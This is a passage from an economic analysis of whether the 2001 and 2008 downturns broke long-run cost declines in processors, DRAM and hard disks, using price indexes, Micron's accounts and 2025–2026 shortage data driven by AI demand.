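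Flamm finds that Intel introduced a new generation of chips roughly every two years from the late 1990s until 2014, including 22-nanometre chips in 2012, as planned. Processors therefore did as well in the 2008 downturn as in the 2001 downturn, measured by the time between generations.

Economists disagree about whether the fall in processor prices slowed. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel blame the apparent slowdown on the official index, which missed price falls once Intel had mostly stopped cutting the list prices of older chips. Their index, based on chips' first-year prices and scores on standard computing tasks, fell by 42% a year from 2009 to 2013.

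Flamm's rival index, based on detailed characteristics of Intel's desktop processors, shows that price declines slowed markedly. He checked Intel's list prices against what retail customers paid. He also found that prices fell more slowly for memory chips and for custom chips made by foundries, and Intel's pricing habits could not have caused those slowdowns.

Flamm attributes the 42% figure mainly to omitted variables. A hedonic index should hold constant everything that affects a chip's price, and a performance score may not capture all of it. Suppose a chip with a large cache scores 100 and sells for $200. A year later, a chip with a smaller cache also scores 100, on tasks that don't need much cache, and sells for $140. A regression on scores alone would show a 30% fall in price. But if a new chip with the large cache would have sold for $180, the like-for-like fall is only 10%. He argues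 that the regression should include features like cache size even if the score measures performance perfectly, because they affect the cost of making the chip.

An index based on clock speed and the number of cores can also err in the opposite direction. If engineers redesign a chip to do more work at the same clock speed, the index will miss the improvement and understate the fall in price. Flamm's tests partly address this problem, because a small set of characteristics explained 99% of the differences in benchmark scores between processors. But the importance of each characteristic varied greatly between benchmarks, so any single average score involves a choice about which programs matter.

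One way to judge the two results is to ask what each would require. With a new generation every two years and constant processing costs, cost per transistor falls by about 29% a year. For the price of performance to fall by 42%, either performance *per transistor* must rise by about 22% a year or the markup must shrink:

0.71 ÷ 1.22 = 0.58

That was easier in the 1990s, when smaller transistors also ran much faster. By 2009 clock speeds had been flat for years, and Flamm's analysis of benchmark data shows that processor performance improved far more slowly in the 2000s than in the late 1990s. Intel could have accepted lower markups, but it had stopped discounting its older chips, so a price war seems unlikely.

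On balance, Flamm has the better case, particularly for the period after 2013, which the other index does not cover. The question is still open for 2009–2013, when new generations were arriving on schedule. His objection shows that the 42% figure could be too high but does not establish the correct one.

### Did the crisis cause the slowdown?

Even if prices did begin to fall more slowly, the financial crisis probably didn't cause most of the change. Clock speeds stalled and growth in Byrne and colleagues' index of technical characteristics slowed in about 2004, at least three years before chipmakers cut spending in 2008.

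The end of the two-year cycle is harder to dismiss. A factory takes four to five years to build, so the damage from projects cancelled in 2009 should have appeared in 2013 or 2014. According to Flamm, the two-year cycle ended in 2014, with the 14-nanometre generation. An analyst who had specified the lag in advance would have to count this as a successful prediction.

The crisis is still an unlikely explanation for the end of the two-year cycle. Makers of logic chips kept paying for the next generation in 2009, and spending across the industry was back near its 2007 level a year later. A single year of low spending should also delay only one generation, after which the two-year cycle would resume, but it never did. Growing technical difficulty explains a permanent change much better.

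The crisis may have done more to hold back wafer sizes. The industry had expected to move to 450-millimetre wafers at the 22-nanometre generation, which Intel reached in 2012. The move would again have spread the cost of processing over 2.25 times the area, but the larger wafers had still not arrived by 2020. Equipment makers would have had to develop a full set of new machines soon after their sales collapsed, so the bust could have helped to end the plan. This is speculation based on timing, and doubts about whether the larger wafers would pay for themselves could have had the same result.

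### Cost per transistor in 2025–2026

It no longer seems safe to assume that costs will fall at their old rates. Flamm concluded in 2021 that the decline in manufacturing costs had slowed greatly over the previous decade, and he expected computing costs to fall far more slowly in future. Chipmakers do not publish current production costs in a form that would extend Intel's 1995–2005 series, so any yearly rate for 2025–2026 is an estimate.

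Under the cost formula, the decline can easily disappear. The first two rows below use Flamm's assumptions about the past, and the others use invented values to show the effect of slower shrinking and more expensive processing.

| Years between generations | Area per transistor | Processing cost per unit of area | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Falls by 50% | No change | −29% a year |
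| 3 | Falls by 50% | No change | −21% a year |
| 3 | Falls by 50% | Rises by 30% | −13% a year |
| 3 | Falls by 30% | Rises by 30% | −3% a year |
| 3 | Falls by 30% | Rises by 50% | +2% a year |

Larger wafers no longer offset the rising cost of processing, so it now adds directly to the cost of each transistor. A forecaster working in 2026 should therefore treat an annual decline in cost per transistor of close to zero as a real possibility, and should not assume 20–30% without new evidence from a manufacturer. The price-performance of a finished chip can still improve faster than this if its designers get more computing out of each transistor.

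## Testing memory chips through repeated gluts and shortages

The processor evidence covers two downturns in a market that one company dominated. Memory makers have gone through at least six downturns since 1985, and in some they sold chips below production cost.

Memory chips provide the best repeated test available of whether unit costs keep falling through busts. A gigabit of DRAM from one company does the same job as a gigabit from another, so buyers switch suppliers over small differences in price, and no maker can hold its price up in a glut. Makers also must commit to factories years before they know what demand will be. The dispute over how to measure quality, which leaves processor prices after 2008 unsettled, hardly arises here because buyers mostly want capacity from a memory chip.

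The drawback is noise. Markups swing so widely that prices alone say little about whether the technology is still improving.

### From shortage to glut and back

Micron, the largest American memory maker, went from record profits to heavy losses in two years. In fiscal 2000, which ended in August, memory was scarce and the company's chip business had a gross margin of 51%. Micron spent about $1.4 billion on equipment and buildings that year and planned to spend more than $2 billion the next.

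Its competitors could see the same prices and had the same reasons to expand. When several companies order factories in the same shortage, the new capacity arrives at about the same time. Existing factories also produce more bits each year, because memory cells shrink and more of them fit on each wafer.

Once supply overtakes demand, prices can fall a long way before anyone stops producing. Suppose a chip costs $2.00, of which $1.20 pays for the factory and past research and $0.80 for materials, labour and electricity. If the price drops to $1.00, the maker loses a dollar on every chip. But it has already spent the $1.20, and each sale brings in $0.20 more than the running cost, so it keeps the factory open. Shutting down would save it money only if the price fell below $0.80.

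By fiscal 2002, Micron was selling memory chips for less than they cost to make (Micron, 2002). It wrote down its inventory by $727 million in 2001 and another $376 million in 2002. It cut capital spending to $760 million and put off finishing a factory in Utah until the market improved. But it raised research spending from $427 million in 2000 to $561 million in 2002, or from 7% of sales to 22%. Makers of logic chips made a similar choice in 2009.

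Weaker companies leave the market at this stage, but their factories often keep adding to supply under new owners, which prolongs the glut. Texas Instruments sold its memory business to Micron in 1998, and Toshiba sold Micron its American DRAM factory in 2002. Qimonda, the last European maker, filed for bankruptcy in early 2009.

Meanwhile, customers keep buying more bits. DRAM volume grew 67% a year from 1995 to 2005 and 43% a year over the following decade, according to DIGITIMES, citing IC Insights. With demand growing that fast, two or three years of low investment are enough to produce the next shortage. Rhines (2019), in *Predicting Semiconductor Business Trends After Moore's Law*, points out that building during a slump looks like a brilliant strategy, but that companies also have to squeeze their capital budgets during slumps.

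DRAM makers can also prolong a glut by investing too heavily. The market-research firm Dataquest (1998) expected supply and demand to move towards balance around the end of 1998, after a large surplus in 1997, but only if the makers restrained their capital spending that year.

### Six downturns

Memory makers report prices, investment and shipments in different ways, so the table combines Micron's fiscal-year figures with industry totals. A dash marks missing data.

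| Downturn | Fall in price per bit | Cut in capital spending | Growth of bits shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | 25% a year over 1985–90, after 43% a year over 1980–85 | – | – |
| 1996–98 | 46%, 75% and 60% in successive years (Micron) | More than 10% in 1997–98 (all chipmakers) | After: 187% in 1999 and 142% in 2000 (Micron) |
| 2001 | 60% in 2001 and 53% in 2002 (Micron) | 54% from 2000 to 2002 (all chipmakers) | Before: 142% in 2000. During: 50% in 2001 and 45% in 2002 (Micron) |
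| 2007–09 | About 30% in 2007 and 50% in 2008 (Micron) | 54% from 2007 to 2009 (all chipmakers) | Before: 67% a year in 1995–2005. After: 43% a year over the next decade, which includes the downturn (all DRAM) |
| 2018–19 | – (prices had risen in 2016–18) | – | – |
| 2022–23 | 46% from 2022 to 2025 (DDR4, a common type of DRAM) | – | – |

The fall for 2007 is calculated from Micron's report that its DRAM price per gigabit in 2008 was about 50% lower than in 2007 and 65% lower than in 2006.

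The downturn of 1985–86 is a poor test of whether technology keeps lowering costs through a bust, because governments intervened. Japanese makers had flooded the market, prices collapsed, and Intel and most other American companies stopped making DRAM. Trade disputes and the agreements that followed affected world prices for about a decade. Prices fell more slowly in those years than before or after, more because of trade policy than because of chip technology.

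Unsold stock is the clearest sign of a glut in the most recent downturns. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®* puts memory inventories at 31 weeks' worth in the first quarter of 2023, with conditions back to normal by 2024. The evidence on whether unit costs keep falling through busts comes mainly from the three downturns between 1996 and 2009.

In those three busts, the price per bit fell by between 65% and 95% over the whole of each bust. Micron's long-run average decline was about 30% a year, so busts made memory prices fall much faster than usual. It is harder to say whether they also lowered production costs.

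### Micron's costs through the 2001 bust

Micron's accounts allow a rough answer. Subtracting operating profit from sales gives the total operating cost of its chip business, including research and overheads. Comparing the change in that cost with the reported growth in megabits sold gives the change in cost per megabit. The effect of inventory write-downs has to be removed, because they shifted some of 2002's costs into 2001.

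For 2001, costs without the effect of write-downs were $4.24 billion, against $3.88 billion the year before, and Micron sold 50% more megabits:

(4.24 ÷ 3.88) ÷ 1.50 = 0.73

That is a fall of 27%.

| Fiscal year | Megabits sold | Price per megabit | Operating cost per megabit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | +187% | −37% | −51% |
| 2000 | +142% | +3% | −36% |
| 2001 | +50% | −60% | −27% |
| 2002 | +45% | −53% | −36% |

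Cost per megabit kept falling through the worst of the bust, by an average of about 32% a year. This was a little slower than in 2000 and much slower than in 1999, when Micron was absorbing the factories it had bought from Texas Instruments. Slower growth in sales volume probably explains some of the difference.

Price and cost moved very differently from year to year, but over the four years they fell at almost the same rate, 41% a year for price and 38% for cost. The period began and ended in a glut, so Micron's margins were poor at both ends and the changes in markup largely cancel out. When only prices are available, they therefore track cost better if measured from trough to trough or from peak to peak.

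### How much of each swing was markup

The 2006 study that split Intel's prices into markup and cost did the same for Micron. It found that quality-adjusted DRAM prices fell by about 15% a year in 1990–95, nearly 54% a year in 1995–2001, and 11% a year in 2001–04.

| Contribution to the average yearly change in price | 1990–95 | 1995–2001 | 2001–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markup | +14.5 points | −14.7 points | +10.9 points |
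| Cost per transistor | −24.6 points | −45.0 points | −24.8 points |
| Other quality changes and measurement error | −1.2 points | −0.5 points | +5.5 points |
| Total, including an interaction term | −14.9% | −53.6% | −11.1% |

A DRAM chip stores each bit with one transistor, so cost per transistor is close to cost per bit.

The decline in prices sped up by 38.7 points after 1995, with markup contributing 29.2 points and cost 20.5. It slowed by 42.5 points after 2001, with markup contributing 25.6 points and cost 20.2. (The interaction term offsets about 10 points in the first case and 9 in the second.) Markup contributed somewhat more than cost in both cases, but the slowdown in Micron's cost decline was still much larger than the 9 points the economists found for Intel.

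The decline in costs slowed less after 2001 than prices alone suggest. Three more years at the earlier rate would have cut a $100 price to $10, but it fell only to $70, seven times what the earlier rate implied. For costs, the figure was about 2.6 times.

The statistical evidence is weak even for the price break. The economists found one break in the last quarter of 1995, significant at the 5% level, and another in the last quarter of 2001, significant only at the 10% level.

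The slower fall in cost still needs explaining, because the industry's planning document had memory makers on a two-year technology cycle as late as 2004. The economists suggest scale and changes in product mix. There is also a technical possibility that the length of the cycle would not reveal. The National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) records a talk in which Flamm explained that DRAM makers had been doing better than smaller features alone would allow. They had found ways to quadruple the bits on a chip while enlarging it by only 37%. If they did that every two years, cost per bit would fall by 41% a year:

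(1.37 ÷ 4)^(1/2) = 0.59

Smaller features alone would cut costs by 29% a year. Micron's costs fell by 45% a year before 2001 and 25% a year after, so the industry may have run short of other ways to pack cells together. That would be a real technical slowdown, but the crash would not have caused it.

Flamm also said in the talk that memory prices could not keep falling by 60% a year, as they had since 1995, and expected the rate to return to about 40%. He was right that the 60% rate would not last, but by the economists' index the annual decline slowed to well below 40%.

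The financial crisis had less visible effect on the price trend. The Bank of Korea's index of DRAM export prices fell by 29% a year from the end of 1999 to early 2005 and by 38% a year from then until late 2011, so the decline did not slow over the period that included the 2008 crash and the recovery. The index cannot separate markup from cost, but it covers enough of both boom and bust that a change in markup alone would be unlikely to hide a halt in technical progress.

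### Whether prices return to their old path

In Farmer and Lafond's model, every shock to cost is permanent. Rhines plots revenue per transistor against cumulative production and argues instead that any departure from the trend line is temporary, so a period above it normally leads to a nearly equal period below. During the memory shortage of 2016–18, prices per transistor rose above the line, and he expected them to fall below it once supply caught up.

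Both views are partly right about memory prices. Markups tend to return to their usual level because high margins attract new factories, and losses drive out companies and investment. Production costs have no such mechanism, so if engineers take four years over a step that used to take two, they won't necessarily make up the lost time later. A forecaster should therefore expect the part of a price swing that comes from markup to reverse, but should not count on the rest to do the same.

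Rhines's claim that the areas above and below the line nearly match is too neat to rely on. His line is also a Wright-type trend, which relates price to cumulative output, so prices could return to it and still fall more slowly each year than before.

### The shortage of 2025–2026

A boom pushed memory prices far above their downward trend in 2025 and 2026, as AI companies and the cloud firms that serve them bought memory faster than makers could supply it.

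Most large buyers pay *contract prices*, which they negotiate with makers for a quarter or longer. According to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), DRAM contract prices rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third. For the fourth quarter it gives an expected rise of 20%, although Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives 10–15% for conventional DRAM. Both forecasts come from the market-research firm TrendForce. Taking the lower one, contract prices multiplied by about 2.8 in nine months:

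1.80 × 1.40 × 1.125 = 2.8

The *spot price*, for immediate delivery, rose much further. Tom's Hardware's *DDR4 spot prices fall for first time in nearly a year* reports that a 16-gigabit DDR4 chip went from about $3.20 to more than $74 in roughly a year. A newer, faster DDR5 chip of the same capacity cost $37. The older chip cost twice as much as the better one, so its price reflected scarcity rather than the cost of production.

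The clearest effect on AI budgets is in TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), published in August. It forecast that the capital spending of the largest cloud companies would grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it would rise from 47% to 68%. Spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would then change by

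1.50 × (0.32 ÷ 0.53) = 0.91

So a budget that grew by half would leave 9% less for everything except memory. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast for memory sales, so the drop should be smaller. But capital spending is still a poor guide to computing power during a shortage, because a larger budget can leave less money for everything other than memory.

Memory makers have responded largely by changing what they produce. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reports that makers are moving their most advanced production to server memory, which could leave less for personal computers in 2027. Long-term agreements that keep prices within a band have held down what some server customers pay. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect the leading makers' DRAM supply to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. This is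 hard to reconcile with TrendForce's forecast that total DRAM output will grow in 2027, unless the shrinkage applies mainly to customers outside the server market.

None of these moves adds a factory. If makers are also ordering new factories, and those take the usual four to five years, the extra output will arrive around 2030 or 2031, regardless of how much AI companies are spending by then. Extensions to existing sites could come sooner.

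The boom was already weakening in late 2026. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecasts of quarterly DRAM price growth in 2027, which start at 5–10% and fall to 0–5%. A week later TrendForce cut its estimates of 2027 memory sales. IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) explains that some cloud companies had begun to reduce their orders for server memory and storage drives, though others quickly took the DRAM they gave up. TrendForce still expects DRAM sales of about $1.15 trillion in 2027, up 69%, though prices may be flat in the second half.

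TrendForce expects prices to fall sooner for NAND flash, the memory that storage drives use to keep data without power. It forecasts a surplus, with contract prices flat or down by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and falling from the second, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026).

If the underlying trend in DRAM prices is a decline of 15% a year from the first quarter of 2026, contract prices would have to fall about 81% in three years to rejoin it by the end of 2029. This is possible, since Micron's prices fell by the same percentage in the two years after 2000. The true gap is probably wider, because prices had already risen substantially before 2026. Anyone who fits a trend starting in late 2026 risks mistaking this correction for rapid technical progress.

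### The slower decline since 2010

The decline in DRAM prices had slowed years before the shortage. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* compares two inflation-adjusted price series. One falls by 36% a year over 1957–2018 and the other by 33% a year over 1991–2019. From 2010 onwards, they fall by only 15% and 12% a year, respectively.

The Bank of Korea's index shows an even sharper change. It fell 38% a year until late 2011, then rose 2% a year over the next five years. The second period ended as the 2016–18 shortage was starting, which exaggerates the change.

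One explanation is that there are fewer makers. By 2011 Samsung, Hynix and Micron had between 80% and 90% of world DRAM sales, and fewer competitors can mean higher markups. But a higher markup slows the fall in prices only while it is still rising. To turn a 33% yearly decline into a 12% decline for nine years, with costs falling as before, the markup would have to multiply by

(0.88 ÷ 0.67)^9 = 11.6

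A maker that started with a markup of 1.1 would end with an operating margin of 92%. Margins did not rise like that in the 2010s, so costs must have been falling more slowly too.

The technical evidence supports the same conclusion and starts earlier. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* quotes the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson on how quickly makers raised the capacity of a DRAM chip. The last column shows how cost per bit would change if each new chip cost as much to make as the one before.

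| Period | Growth in capacity per chip | Implied fall in cost per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Two decades before 1998 | Fourfold every three years | 37% a year |
| 1998–2006 | Double every two years | 29% a year |
| 2006–2010 | Double in four years | 16% a year |

The assumption about chip costs is crude, but the 16% is close to how fast prices fell after 2010. Capacity growth first slowed in 1998, when many companies still made DRAM. Hennessy and Patterson blame the slowdown on the difficulty of manufacturing the memory cell.

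Slower growth in output may have contributed to the slowdown. With Lafond and colleagues' exponent of 0.68 for DRAM, Wright's formula implies that cost falls by 29% a year when output grows steadily at 67%, and by 22% when it grows at 43%. That difference would account for less than half of the slowdown. The slowdown could also have caused output to grow more slowly, since customers add memory more slowly when it stops getting cheaper.

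Having fewer makers could still have contributed to the slowdown indirectly, if companies with little competition felt less pressure to move quickly to the next generation. Busts would then be partly to blame, because they drove competitors out. But the timing suggests this was not the main cause. Prices kept falling by more than 30% a year for over a decade after Texas Instruments left, and the time between generations had already lengthened before Qimonda failed.

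The chips that train AI models use *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of DRAM chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly. Its price per gigabyte rose by about 35% between 2023 and 2025, before the worst of the shortage, because taller stacks are harder to manufacture and package. The price of ordinary DDR4 nearly halved between 2022 and 2025. Applying the DRAM trend to AI hardware would therefore wrongly predict a falling price for one of its most expensive parts. For ordinary DRAM, a price decline of 12–15% a year is a better default than the historical 33–36%, and projections should start from a price that predates the shortage.

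## Testing disk storage before and after 2010

Disk drives departed from their earlier cost trend more clearly than processors or memory chips did, but the timing doesn't fit the idea that busts end such trends. Prices kept falling quickly through the dot-com crash and the financial crisis. The decline slowed sharply from about 2010, when chipmakers were already doubling their investment again.

### Recording density and the Kryder rate

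A hard disk drive stores data as tiny magnetised patches on spinning platters. If engineers fit more patches on each square inch, a drive holds more data for roughly the same materials and labour. According to The Register's *Kryder's law craps out*, the trend of rising density is named after Mark Kryder, who was Seagate's chief technology officer when *Scientific American* interviewed him about it in 2005. The *Kryder rate* is the yearly percentage fall in dollars per gigabyte.

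If density rises by 60% in a year and a platter costs the same to make, a gigabyte costs 1 ÷ 1.60 = 0.625 times as much, a fall of 37.5%. Makers also cut costs by improving their factories and putting more platters in each drive. *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW* (DSHR's Blog, 2013) gives the researcher Daniel Rosenthal's estimate that density accounts for about three quarters of the fall in cost.

AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* finds that storage prices fell tenfold about every 4.6 years between 1955 and 2015, a Kryder rate of about 39% a year.

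### Disk prices through 2001 and 2008

The Federal Reserve publishes a quarterly, quality-adjusted price index for storage systems, which combine drives with the equipment that controls them. For bare drives, the best evidence is the cheapest advertised price per gigabyte. *Historical Notes about the Cost of Hard Drive Storage Space* collects such prices up to April 2004, mostly from Canadian shops, and *Terabyte Update* has a few for 2007–2009. The table gives the yearly fall in the index and in the bare-drive prices.

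| Downturn and series | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, storage systems | 38% (during 2000) | 39% (late 2000 to late 2002) | 37% (late 2002 to late 2004) |
| 2001, cheapest drives | 57% (February 1998 to December 2000) | 51% (December 2000 to August 2002) | 30% (August 2002 to April 2004) |
| 2008, storage systems | 21% (late 2005 to late 2007) | 27% (late 2007 to late 2009) | 27% (late 2009 to mid-2011) |
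| 2008, cheapest drives | 39% (May 2007 to July 2008) | 35% (July 2008 to September 2009) | – |

The retail rates for 2001 come from prices of C$78.20, C$6.90, C$2.07 and C$1.15 per gigabyte, including tax. The rates are very sensitive to the choice of date. Three weeks after the C$2.07 offer, the cheapest drive on the list cost C$2.59 per gigabyte. If that price is used to divide the bust from the years after it, prices fell 43% a year during the bust and 40% a year afterwards.

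For 2008, the price of the cheapest gigabyte fell from 27 US cents to 15 and then 9. Records from Backblaze, an online backup company that buys drives by the thousand, give a rough figure for the blank cell. *HDD Cost/GB Calculated on 75,000 Drives* (Klein, 2017) shows that the company's average cost per gigabyte fell by 45% between January 2009 and January 2011, or 26% a year, although that period includes part of the bust.

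Neither downturn interrupted the fall in prices. These records don't include the drive makers' revenue or capital spending, so we can't tell from them how large a cut in investment the trend survived. Output held up after at least the first crash. Grochowski (2003) reports that makers produced nearly 200 million drives in 2002.

Cuts in factory investment should also affect disks sooner than chips. Igami and Uetake (2016), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, note that drive makers' production equipment becomes obsolete within a few quarters, so they have to keep replacing it. If they had stopped in 2008, the decline in costs should have slowed by 2009 or 2010, not several years later. Cuts in research would take longer to affect costs.

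### The slowdown around 2010

*Prices for Data Storage Equipment and the State of IT Innovation* (Byrne, 2015) compares the growth of recording density with a long price series collected by John McCallum. The third column below converts density into cost as above, assuming that the cost of making a platter stays constant.

| Period | Yearly growth in density | Fall in cost from density alone | Actual fall in price per gigabyte |
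|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1996 | 60% | 38% | 40% |
| 1996–2003 | 100% | 50% | 51% |
| 2003–2010 | 30% | 23% | 34% |
| 2010–2014 | 10% | 9% | 13% |

Prices followed storage density closely, so a technical slowdown is a far more likely cause of the slower price decline than a change in profit margins. The decline also slowed in two steps. In round figures that Boing Boing (2011) reprints, a gigabyte cost $100 in 1997, $10 in 2000, $1 in 2004 and 10 cents in 2010, so successive tenfold falls took three, four and six years.

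The step in 2003 came soon enough after the dot-com crash that lost research could have contributed to it. Density had been growing unusually fast since 1996, but its growth then slowed to half the pre-1996 rate, so the end of an exceptional period doesn't fully explain the step. In *Hard Disk Storage Deflation*, Friese, Wiley and colleagues (2008) fitted a single decline of 44% a year to 318 drive prices from 1996 to 2008. The fit was good, but a steep line can easily fit twelve years of data well even if the decline slowed at the end.

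The step in 2010 has a well-documented technical cause. Smaller magnetic patches need smaller grains of magnetic material, and heat at ordinary temperatures can flip the magnetization of very small grains, erasing the data. Engineers can choose a material that resists flipping, but then the drive's write head can't flip it either. In *heat-assisted magnetic recording*, a laser briefly heats the spot during writing so the head can flip it. Manufacturers had to fit a laser into a mass-produced drive and make it last for years.

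Kryder had not expected progress to slow so much. In 2009 he forecast that a small two-platter drive would hold more than 40 terabytes by 2020. When The Register checked the forecast with six years left, such platters held about half a terabyte each. Meeting it would have required roughly a fortyfold increase in density, or 85% a year, but density was growing by about 10% a year.

The industry was already struggling to move to heat-assisted recording in 2013 and still has not finished, though Seagate is further along than Western Digital. Borecraft's *WD's road to 100TB hard drives runs through a sold-out 2026* describes Western Digital's plan to use its existing method for drives of up to 60 terabytes, then switch fully to heat-assisted recording and reach 100 terabytes by 2029.

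Larger drives also began taking longer to become cheaper per gigabyte than smaller ones. In 2011, Backblaze found that 3-terabyte drives cost less per gigabyte than 2-terabyte drives within a few months. By 2017, 6-terabyte drives had been on sale for at least three years and still cost more per gigabyte than 4-terabyte drives. Klein wondered whether customers had stopped demanding larger drives, keeping production volumes low. Weak demand could have made the problem worse, but it wouldn't explain why density growth had slowed across the industry.

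The Federal Reserve's index for storage systems fell by 23% a year from 2010 to 2016, barely slower than the 24% a year from 2004 to 2010. Byrne's original version had a clearer slowdown after 2009, but most of it disappeared when the Federal Reserve updated the index. Storage systems probably differed from bare drives partly because system makers were using more flash memory, whose capacity was growing faster. Buyers who could use any kind of storage therefore lost less from the slowdown than buyers who needed disks.

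### The floods in Thailand

In October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed about 40% of the world's disk manufacturing capacity (*Patting Myself On The Back*, DSHR's Blog, 2017). Byrne reports that drive prices rose by 63% in 2012. Klein's *Farming Hard Drives* (2013) reports that Backblaze spent an extra $1 million on storage and that prices took two years to return to their pre-flood level.

Even then, prices had only returned to their old *level*. Two years without any decline would leave a gigabyte at 2.3 times its old path if prices had previously fallen by 34% a year:

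1 ÷ 0.66² = 2.3

Prices would have had to fall faster than usual afterwards to make up for the shortage, but they fell more slowly. Backblaze's average cost dropped by 26% between January 2015 and January 2017, or 14% a year, well after the shortage ended. The floods are therefore a poor explanation for the slowdown, which began the year before the floods.

### How far prices left the old trend

David Rosenthal, who writes DSHR's Blog, studied disk prices because archives need to know what it costs to keep data indefinitely. If storage costs $1 in the first year and the price falls by a fraction k every year, the total cost, ignoring interest, is

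1 + (1 − k) + (1 − k)² + … = 1/k

At a Kryder rate of 40%, storing the data forever costs $2.50 in total, only a little more than a few years of storage. At 14%, it costs about $7.

Rosenthal and Preeti Gupta, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, found that disk storage in 2014 cost more than seven times what it would have if the price trend up to 2010 had continued. They projected that by 2020 the gap would be 130-fold if prices fell 20% a year after 2014, and 300-fold if they fell 10% a year.

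These figures depend heavily on the assumed trend. For the gap to grow from 7 to 130 in six years while prices fall by 20% a year, the old trend must fall by about 51% a year:

1 − 0.80 ÷ (130 ÷ 7)^(1/6) = 0.51

That matches the late 1990s, but Byrne's figures for 2003–2010 have prices falling by only 34%. Using that rate, and the 13% a year recorded for 2010–2014, the gap in 2014 is

(0.87 ÷ 0.66)⁴ = 3.0

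A threefold gap is a better estimate of what went wrong after 2010, because the sevenfold figure includes some of the earlier slowdown.

Whether the slowdown after 2010 counts as a statistical break depends on how long it lasted. Farmer and Lafond's disk series fell by 44% a year on average. Prices in 2014 were about 1.9 standard deviations above that trend, using their allowance for correlated shocks, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Backblaze's costs fell by only about 11% a year from early 2011 to late 2022. By the end of that period, they were about 2.8 standard deviations above the trend, allowing for 2% inflation. This is much stronger evidence of a break than the processor or memory data provide.

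The decline has continued, though. Klein announced in 2017 that the "race to zero" was over, but Backblaze admitted in *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* (2022) that this was wrong. The company paid 11.4 cents per gigabyte in 2009 and 1.44 cents in 2022. It describes this as a fall of 0.52% a month, but that figure is the total percentage fall divided by the number of months. The compound rate is 1.2% a month, or about 14% a year.

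### Did the 2008–09 slump contribute?

Drive makers short of cash in 2009 might have postponed research on heat-assisted recording, which would have delayed the products that depended on it. Weak companies might also have sold themselves to rivals, leaving fewer companies to compete on density.

The timing doesn't fit well with the explanation that research cuts caused the slowdown. Density growth slowed in 2010, only about a year after the worst of the slump, and new recording methods take much longer than a year to get from the laboratory to a factory. As with processors after 2008, a year or two of cuts should have caused only a temporary delay, but the old rate has never returned. Smaller research budgets could have lengthened the delay, but they are unlikely to have created the physical problem.

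Mergers reduced the number of disk makers from about a dozen to three in twenty years. The last two large deals closed after the slowdown had begun. Seagate completed its purchase of Samsung's disk business in December 2011, and Western Digital completed its purchase of Hitachi's in March 2012. An industry veteran told Igami and Uetake in an interview that companies mostly merged to remove competitors, because buying a rival was cheaper than competing with it. A slump could encourage such mergers by making rivals even cheaper to buy.

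Higher profit margins after the mergers can't explain a threefold gap. Even if makers had been selling at production cost in 2010, they would have needed a 67% gross margin by 2014 to triple prices relative to cost, which is higher than Western Digital's margin in the severe shortage of 2026.

Fewer competitors might still have weakened the incentive to innovate. Igami and Uetake estimate that this incentive rises steeply as the number of firms goes from one to three and then mostly levels off, which suggests the move to three makers did limited harm. But their model takes industry-wide density growth as given and measures each company's innovation relative to it, so it can't show whether mergers slowed density growth itself.

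The slump probably made a small contribution at most. Stronger evidence for it would have to come from the companies' records:

- Research budgets for 2007–2011, together with internal launch dates for heat-assisted drives. If the companies that cut research most in 2009 also postponed their launches most, the slump probably mattered. If the dates had already slipped before late 2008, it probably didn't.
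- Board papers from the companies that sold their disk businesses. These would help the case only if losses in 2008–09 prompted the sales, and if the buyers then cut research that the separate companies would have continued.

### Disk prices in 2025–2026

In 2022, Backblaze predicted that a gigabyte would cost 1 cent by mid-2025, which was nearly right. According to Club386's *HDD prices climb 46% in just four months* (2026), a 24-terabyte Seagate drive cost $249–299 for most of 2025, or 1.0–1.2 cents per gigabyte. In January 2026 it cost $389, or 1.6 cents per gigabyte, which was more than Backblaze paid for bulk orders in 2022.

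AI data centres need large amounts of cheap storage, and hard drive makers have been selling them most of what they produce. AppleInsider's *Thanks AI, hard drives aren't going to get cheaper anytime soon* (2026) reports that early in 2026 Western Digital had almost no capacity left for the year, and that cloud companies provided 89% of its revenue. Udinmwen's *AI infrastructure fuels rising cloud storage demand across data centres* (2026) reports that by August, Seagate's customers were trying to secure drives for 2029.

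Contract prices at first moved more slowly than shop prices. Tom's Hardware's *HDD prices spike as AI infrastructure and China's PC push collide* reports that they rose by about 4% in the last quarter of 2025, and attributes the rise partly to government-driven demand for PCs in China. By June 2026, contract prices had risen for five quarters in a row, by increasing amounts (TechNews, *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大*, 2026). In September, *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that drive prices had doubled.

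Much of the increase has gone into profit. Western Digital's gross margin rose from 43.9% to 58.1% in a year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Western Digital Q1 2027* (2026). Its prices therefore rose from 1.78 to 2.39 times production cost, an increase of 34%. If the margin returned to its earlier level, prices would fall about 25% without any technical progress. They could fall further, because contract prices had begun to rise before the earlier of the two quarters.

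As with DRAM, a projection should start from a price before the shortage. If the price of a gigabyte fell 14% a year from about 1.1 cents in mid-2025, it would be about 0.8 cents in mid-2027, half the January 2026 shop price.

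## Testing bandwidth in the telecom collapse of 2000-2002

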